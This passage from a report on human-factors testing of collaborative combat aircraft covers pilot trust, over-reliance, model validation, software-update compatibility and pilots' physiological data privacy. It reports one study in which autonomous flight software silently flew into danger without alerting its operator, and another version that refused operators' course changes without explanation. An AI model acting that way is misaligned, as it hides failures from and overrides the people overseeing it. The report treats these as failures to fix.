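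Pilots who expect the system to prevent every crash might fly lower or more aggressively, and could use the marks to judge how close to the ground they can get. Lyons and colleagues raise this risk but don't report that it happened. The Air Force could check by comparing how low pilots fly on similar missions before and after they get the system. If they fly lower afterwards, the calculation of lives saved has to allow for it.

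CCA designers could use the nuisance budget to decide when software should override a pilot's order. They would have pilots steer simulated CCAs towards each other and record when the pilots correct the paths themselves. Software that waits until just after that point would rarely interfere with an attentive pilot. It would need a wider margin than Auto-GCAS, however, because a data-link delay could make the pilot's correction arrive late.

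### When the person becomes the safeguard

Auto-GCAS leaves the flying to the pilot and rarely steps in. If software takes over collision avoidance entirely, the person has to step in when the software fails. In *Run Time Assurance and Human AI Fluency*, Agbeyibor, Ruia and colleagues studied this arrangement with 27 people, 22 of whom had no flight experience. Each sat in a mock-up of an autonomous surveillance aircraft and identified ships off a coast while the software flew. Some ships were armed and could damage the aircraft if it came within range.

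The passive version of the software followed a search pattern, and the person had to redirect it around armed ships. The proactive version steered around them by itself and displayed its planned path. Everyone used both versions with 10 slow ships and with 20 ships moving three times as fast.

When there were 10 ships, the aircraft took almost no damage with either version. When there were 20, it generally took less damage with the proactive version. But sometimes the software could not find a safe path and flew the aircraft into an armed ship's range without warning the person. *Towards Safe Collaboration Between Autonomous Pilots and Human Crews* attributes at least five unusually high damage scores to these failures.

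That paper argues that the proactive version ensures a minimum quality even from the least skilled operator, because scores under high load varied less (an interquartile range of 0.057, against 0.163 for the passive version). But an interquartile range covers only the middle half of the scores, so it leaves out the worst quarter, where a silent failure would appear. The proactive version improved the typical result, but anyone deciding whether to put a crew on board would need to know about the worst results.

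The failures also show why a catch rate measured in quiet conditions can mislead. More ships made it harder for the software to find a path and gave the person more to do, so the software was most likely to need help when the person had the least attention to spare.

The evidence that people lost awareness is less clear. In the runs with 20 ships, correct answers fell from 70.3% with the passive version to 44.4% with the proactive version, a difference of about seven people. Each run had only one question, and in the paper's examples the question differs between conditions. After the passive version, people had to say how many red targets had appeared, while after the proactive version they had to name the quarter of the search area with the fewest ships, which may be harder to remember. Eye tracking showed that people looked at the control screen about as much with both versions.

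The software could detect that it had no safe path, but it didn't tell anyone. *Towards Safe Collaboration* treats the uncorrected failures as over-reliance, which may be accurate, but that explanation alone would miss the most obvious fix. STPA would produce a requirement that when the software can't find a safe path, it must alert the person at once and begin a prearranged manoeuvre, such as turning away from the nearest armed ship.

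People said in interviews that automatic avoidance made them trust the software more, and those who experienced a failure said their trust then fell. They were willing to let it navigate in open areas but not close to enemy ships, where it was weak. Some of them learned of this weakness only by flying into range.

Agbeyibor and colleagues also tested two other versions. One sometimes refused people's requests to change course and didn't explain why, and it caused the most frustration. The other could suggest a better search pattern for the person to accept or reject. People using it had the highest awareness scores with 20 ships, though the doubt about the questions applies to these scores too. Still, asking the person to review a plan is a plausible way to keep them involved, as long as the software doesn't wait for an answer when a collision is seconds away.

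## Checking the models in flight and after software updates

An error analysis depends on figures such as the six seconds a pilot needs to respond to a collision warning. These figures are predictions until tests with pilots confirm them, first in simulators and then in the air. They can also go out of date, because a software update may change which mistakes pilots have to watch for.

### Giving a pilot model a chance to fail

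A validation test is useful only if the model could fail it. The modeller should therefore take four steps:

1. Freeze the predictions. Before the test, the modeller records the model's version, its settings and every predicted number, and gives the record to someone else.
2. Use new pilots and new missions. Andrews checked a model against the same battles that had supplied its inputs, which is a much easier test.
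3. Compare the model's errors with those of a simple baseline, such as always guessing the average from earlier tests.
4. State where designers must not use the model.

Suppose a model predicts how long pilots will take to answer the fuel message in four new missions, and the average in earlier tests was seven seconds:

| New mission | Observed (seconds) | Model | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight to the combat area | 4 | 5 | 7 |
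| Patrol | 5 | 5 | 7 |
| Intercept | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Missile attack | 11 | 8 | 7 |

The model's average error is 1.25 seconds, half the baseline's 2.5. But its prediction for the missile attack, when a delay matters most, is three seconds too short. The modeller should say that designers can use the model for the quieter phases but not to set deadlines during an attack. Adjusting the model until it gives 11 seconds wouldn't remove this limit. The adjusted model would first have to predict the response time in another attack accurately.

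The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational testing of autonomous and AI-enabled systems, has a similar safeguard for software. Testers must keep an independent set of test data that the developers never see. A CCA programme could set aside a few pilots' data in the same way.

### From a desktop to an exercise

Each stage of testing adds some realism and takes away some control:

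| Stage | Risk | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop simulation | Testers can stage any failure, but nobody is in danger | Shows conflicts between simple tasks, without real flying | Shows early reactions to advice, with little at stake |
| Cockpit simulator | Testers can stage a near collision safely, but pilots know it is safe | Combines flying, radio and tablet, usually without g-forces | Shows whether pilots accept wrong advice in a realistic cockpit |
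| Surrogate aircraft | Collision is possible, so testers can stage only mild failures | Adds g-forces, weather and real data-link delays | Shows whether pilots rely on a real aircraft, though it isn't the final CCA |
| Operational exercise | Many aircraft share the sky, but nobody fires at them | Adds messages from other units, but is hard to repeat | Shows reliance in near-normal use, with few failures to learn from |

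*Live, virtual and constructive* testing combines real aircraft, people in simulators and computer-generated forces. For example, testers could have a pilot flying a real F-22 command a simulated CCA, then make the CCA commit a dangerous error. The pilot would know, however, that the CCA can't hit anyone.

People should take part in tests while the software is still easy to change. *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy* (2026) recommends early tests with operators to set limits on what the software may decide and to design handovers. The same equipment can later be used to train operators. In *Trust between operators, CCAs starts with simulations*, Stassis (2026) reports that Kendall, the former Air Force secretary, expects simulations and exercises to build trust in CCAs. If a flight produces a surprise, testers should recreate it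 in the simulator, where they can repeat it with more pilots.

### The same task in virtual and real buildings

Testers also need to know which simulator results will hold in the real world. In *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming*, Dallas, Getachew and colleagues (2026) compared how 28 people guarded computer servers in two university buildings. Half walked around the real buildings, and half used an on-screen replica in which they moved at their own measured walking speed. Robots patrolled the server rooms and sent alerts about intruders, while participants also had to keep the servers from overheating. Each participant completed three 15-minute trials.

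| Measure | Real buildings | Virtual buildings | Did it carry over? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for stopping intruders, last trial | 0.88 | 0.91 | No significant difference |
| Trust and situation awareness | Similar scores | Similar scores | No significant difference |
| Workload, last trial (of 100) | 69.6 | 58.3 | No (p = 0.046) |
| Main kind of effort | Physical | Mental | No |
| Usual strategy | Stay in the monitoring room | Patrol the buildings | No |
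| Basis of trust | Seeing the robots and checking in person | The accuracy of the alerts | No |

Dallas and colleagues conclude that virtual tests are a good proxy for overall performance and human factors, but the evidence is weak. With 14 people in each group, the study would probably not have detected a difference smaller than about one standard deviation. For the intruder score, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 3 points lower in the virtual buildings to 9 points higher. To show that two settings give similar results, testers should first decide how large a difference they could tolerate, then check that the whole interval falls within that limit.

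The difference in overall workload is also uncertain, because an analysis of all three trials found no significant effect of the setting (p = 0.168). The split between physical and mental effort is clearer. The differences in strategy and trust come from interviews and comments during the task, and the researchers who sorted these comments knew which setting each person had been in.

Fighter pilots sit in both the simulator and the aircraft, so the extra walking has no direct equivalent. But g-forces could add physical effort that a simulator leaves out. If the simulator also demanded more mental effort, for instance because its controls felt unfamiliar, the two errors could cancel out and the total workload score would look right. Testers should therefore compare the separate NASA-TLX scales as well as the total. They should also compare what pilots do. A pilot who sends CCAs far ahead in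 the simulator but keeps them close in flight is doing different tasks, so a task network based on the simulator would misrepresent the pilot's work in flight.

### Trust over 200 hours of flight tests

An optionally piloted aircraft can fly with or without a pilot on board. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 200 hours of test data from 2021 to 2023. The aircraft was a two-seat light aeroplane that could taxi, take off, cruise and land under the control of software from the Canadian company Ribbit.

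Nobody recorded trust during the flights. Afterwards, three engineers and two pilots from the test team studied cockpit video, instrument displays and graphs of the aircraft's behaviour. They estimated how much they had trusted the software at each moment, from 0 to 1, and how much trust they had needed to leave it in control. They based these estimates partly on when the pilot had switched the software off, where the pilot's hands were and how far the aircraft had strayed from its planned path.

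How much pilots needed to trust the software changed with the phase of flight. They needed little trust during taxiing, although they sometimes took over because the software drove more gently than they liked. They needed more on take-off, when they kept a hand over the switch that disengaged the software. A sudden drop of the nose just after take-off caused distrust even when it was safe. In cruise, trust grew slowly as the software held its course more precisely than the pilot could. Pilots needed the most trust on landing.

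Pilots also accepted larger and faster test movements when they were flying than when the software was, even though they knew the software had finer control. This fits the Army finding that willingness to use automation depends on the task. It also suggests that a pilot's confidence in software can depend on how its flying feels as well as how accurate it is.

The review gives good evidence of what the crew did, but the trust curves are an interpretation. The crew partly inferred distrust from the moments when a pilot took over, so the curves can't independently show that distrust caused the takeovers. The method can also explain any takeover as either a fall in trust or a rise in the trust needed, but an impatient pilot may take over during taxiing while trusting the software completely. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the flights weren't designed to study trust, and that models based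 on lists of factors can't yet predict trust quantitatively.

In a better flight test, the pilot would give a quick trust rating at fixed points and explain each takeover soon afterwards. The test would also repeat the same manoeuvre with different software behaviour, so that the predictions could be proved wrong. The results might apply more to a software-flown F-16 than to collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), because a pilot in another aircraft can't feel a CCA's nose drop.

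### What is public about CCA tests in 2026

Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, report that two YFQ-42As and two YFQ-44As flew from Nevada to Florida in early December 2026 for Emerald Flag, the first large exercise for CCAs. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett of the Experimental Operations Unit had said in September that the CCAs would join older and newer crewed fighters in an attack on enemy air power. The exercise usually focuses on networks and command systems, so it is a good chance to measure how often orders fail or arrive late.

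Bartlett expects small steps like this to produce "intangibles like trust in the CCA". But a week without failures would probably raise pilots' trust whether or not the software was reliable, so the Air Force would also need to measure over-reliance and under-reliance.

An earlier test at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida dealt more directly with human factors. An F-15E and an F-16 worked with two XQ-58 drones, standing in for CCAs, in a simulated fight beyond visual range. According to a panel reported by Aerospace America (2026), the main aim was to understand the workload and awareness of a pilot who manages drones while flying their own aircraft. The test led to recommendations on how to display the software's status and intentions. Major Trent McMullen, whose team ran the tests, said that connecting the software to older hardware and data links had been harder than creating it. The software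 also had to request permission before each simulated shot, which would give testers a record of compliance.

The public accounts omit the number of pilots, their workload scores, the rate of wrong approvals and the recommendations themselves. They also omit how many CCAs each pilot will direct at Emerald Flag and what the Air Force will measure there. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a takeover time could help an enemy work out when a pilot is most vulnerable. But without these details, outsiders can't tell whether pilots did well because the design is good or because the test was easy.

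### How a better update can make the pair worse

A pilot learns where software tends to fail and checks it there, but an update can move the failures somewhere else. Suppose software identifies 500 targets in clear conditions and 500 among decoys, and the pilot accepts every identification in clear conditions but catches 90% of the errors among decoys. If an update moves errors from the decoys to clear conditions, the pilot will miss more of them.

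| Version | Errors in clear conditions | Errors among decoys | Total errors | Errors that get past the pilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 10 | 90 | 100 | 10 + 9 = 19 |
| New | 40 | 20 | 60 | 40 + 2 = 42 |

The update removes 40% of the software's errors, but more than twice as many get past the pilot as before, because the pilot's old habit of checking no longer suits the updated software.

In *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) found this effect in an online game. Players decided whether objects were defective, with advice that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16, so a player who accepted everything would earn nothing on average. Players could also ask for a perfect answer, which earned nothing. To make money, they had to learn where the advice failed, such as on blue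 squares.

Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update made the advice 85% accurate. Players did better than with no update if it only removed errors, but worse if it also introduced errors on objects the advice used to get right. They recovered as they learned the new pattern of errors, but a pilot might have to learn it in combat. The game was far simpler than air combat and its players were not experts, so the results support the mechanism but can't predict the size of the effect for pilots.

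Bansal and colleagues measure an update's compatibility as

C = cases that both versions get right / cases that the old version got right

In the CCA example, suppose that the new version fixes 70 of the old errors among decoys and adds 30 errors in clear conditions. The old version got 900 cases right and the new one still gets 870 of them right, so C is 0.97. This high score doesn't show that all 30 new errors are in the conditions where the pilot doesn't check. Testers should therefore also calculate C for the cases that pilots usually accept unchecked, where it is 460/490, or 0.94.

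Developers can penalise new errors when they retrain the software, though this usually reduces accuracy. In *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020) improved this trade-off by about 20% on average by adapting the software to individual users. This would be awkward for a CCA that dozens of people use, since its behaviour could change at each handover.

### A release check for the update

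The following check, for the same update, uses invented figures. The modeller finalises the predictions before the flights begin. Twenty pilots who know the old version then fly both versions in a cockpit simulator, and half of them start with the new one. With each version, every pilot gives 40 orders and receives six wrong recommendations hidden among many right ones.

| Measure | Old, observed | New, predicted | New, observed | Limit | Reason for the limit |
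|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workload rating in the busiest minute (of 100) | 58 | 54 | 61 | 65 | In earlier tests, pilots flew less accurately above 65 |
| Over-reliance | 19% | 19% | 45% | 32% | More errors would get through than before |
| Time within which 95% of takeovers occur | 6.1 s | 6.0 s | 6.4 s | 7 s | The warning comes 16 seconds before a collision, the turn takes 8 and the data link 1 |
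| Orders lost, misread or not confirmed in time | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% | One failure in 40 orders is the most that pilots say they can correct without dropping another task |

The limit on over-reliance is the share of the new software's errors that pilots can accept without letting through more errors than before. The old software was wrong 10% of the time and pilots accepted 19% of its errors, so 1.9% of all its recommendations were errors that pilots accepted. The new software is wrong 6% of the time, so the limit is 1.9/6, or about 32%. Pilots accept 45% of its errors (approximate 95% confidence interval 36% to 54%), so 2.7% of all recommendations are accepted errors and the update fails. Allowing for repeated decisions by the same pilots would widen the interval somewhat, but the result is still a strong reason to stop the release.

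Of the 54 wrong recommendations that pilots accepted with the new version, 50 were in clear conditions. The pilot model did not predict this because it assumed that pilots would catch the same share of errors in all conditions. It also predicted that workload would fall, but it rose. The modeller should correct both assumptions and test the model again before anyone uses it to approve another update.

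The developers could fix the new errors, or the squadron could train pilots to check targets in clear conditions. Either change needs another test, preferably with new pilots, because those in the first test now expect the errors. The Air Force could keep using the old target software in the meantime. The Department of Defense manual requires testers to support ways of returning to an earlier version or a safer mode if a system in service performs badly.

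A trial with 20 pilots won't fit Jensen's goal of flying corrected software the next morning. A practical compromise would be to test every update automatically on a large set of recorded situations. An update that adds no errors where pilots don't check, and changes no displays, messages or handovers, could go ahead with close monitoring. Any other update would first need to be tested with pilots in a simulator.

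### What US defence rules require

Rules on human systems integration, which means designing a system around the people who operate and maintain it, apply from the start of a programme. Department of Defense (DoD) Instruction 5000.95 requires the programme manager to plan early for seven areas of this work, according to the Defense Acquisition University's guide *Human Systems Integration (HSI)*. *DoD Instruction 5000.88, Engineering* (2020) adds frequent, repeated checks with users under defined operational conditions. *DoW Issuances*, the official list under the department's new name, the Department of War, includes both instructions and a 2024 instruction on validating simulations.

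DoD Manual 5000.101 is more specific about autonomy. Testers must evaluate whether users can predict and interpret the system's actions, and recognise and respond to unexpected ones. Programmes must also plan how they will monitor the system and which changes will require new tests. They choose their own limits for workload or over-reliance, so in a release check the reasons for those limits matter as much as the numbers.

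The manual's procedures don't yet apply to reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or to generative AI. Eglin's tests with XQ-58s included software trained by reinforcement learning. If a CCA's tactics come from such software, its testers will need procedures that the manual doesn't supply. The Department of Defense's broader *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) still covers operational testing.

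The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) offers methods for testing earlier, including surrogate aircraft and STPA, and for testing after the military has accepted a system. It is guidance and doesn't assign duties. It acknowledges that the department's models and measures of human-autonomy teams are not yet comprehensive or mature. A programme could therefore follow every rule and still rely on a pilot model that nobody has properly validated.

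### Protecting data from pilots' bodies

Testing these models may involve recording pilots' heart rate, breathing or gaze. The Air Force has flown the F-16 with Integrated Cockpit Sensing, a system that also measures skin temperature and oxygen supply to the brain. In early 2024, four F-16 pilots tested it in Nevada and six test pilot school students used it for a project in California. Wetsig (2024), in *AFRL-developed physiological monitoring system undergoes flight tests*, reports that the system detected a faulty oxygen mask and a deliberate interruption of the oxygen supply. Its developers hope to eventually connect it to the aircraft so that the aircraft can help an incapacitated pilot.

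Sensors that warn a pilot about low oxygen could save the pilot's life, but their recordings could also suggest that the pilot panicked, slept badly or has a heart problem. Pilots who fear for their careers may refuse to wear the sensors or avoid difficult missions while wearing them, and the data would then misrepresent how pilots normally behave.

The *DECISIVE Test Methods Handbook* (2022), a guide to testing small drones, says that trust experiments will probably need a research protocol and recommends review by an ethics board. The official list of defence rules also includes instructions on privacy and on assessing how information systems affect it.

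For a CCA test, the programme should add some specific limits:

- Someone outside the pilot's chain of command asks for consent, and refusing has no effect on the pilot's career.
- The test team may use the data to assess the software but not to rank or promote pilots.
- A doctor sees signs of a serious medical problem, under conditions that the pilot agreed to before the flight.
- The team stores names separately, limits who can see the raw recordings and sets a date for deleting them.

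Removing names does little to protect the pilots' privacy when only four took part, because anyone with the flight schedule could work out who flew. The team should publish group results where possible and treat the individual recordings as identifiable. Anyone who later wants to use the recordings for another purpose, such as developing software that adapts to each pilot's stress, should ask the pilots for permission again.
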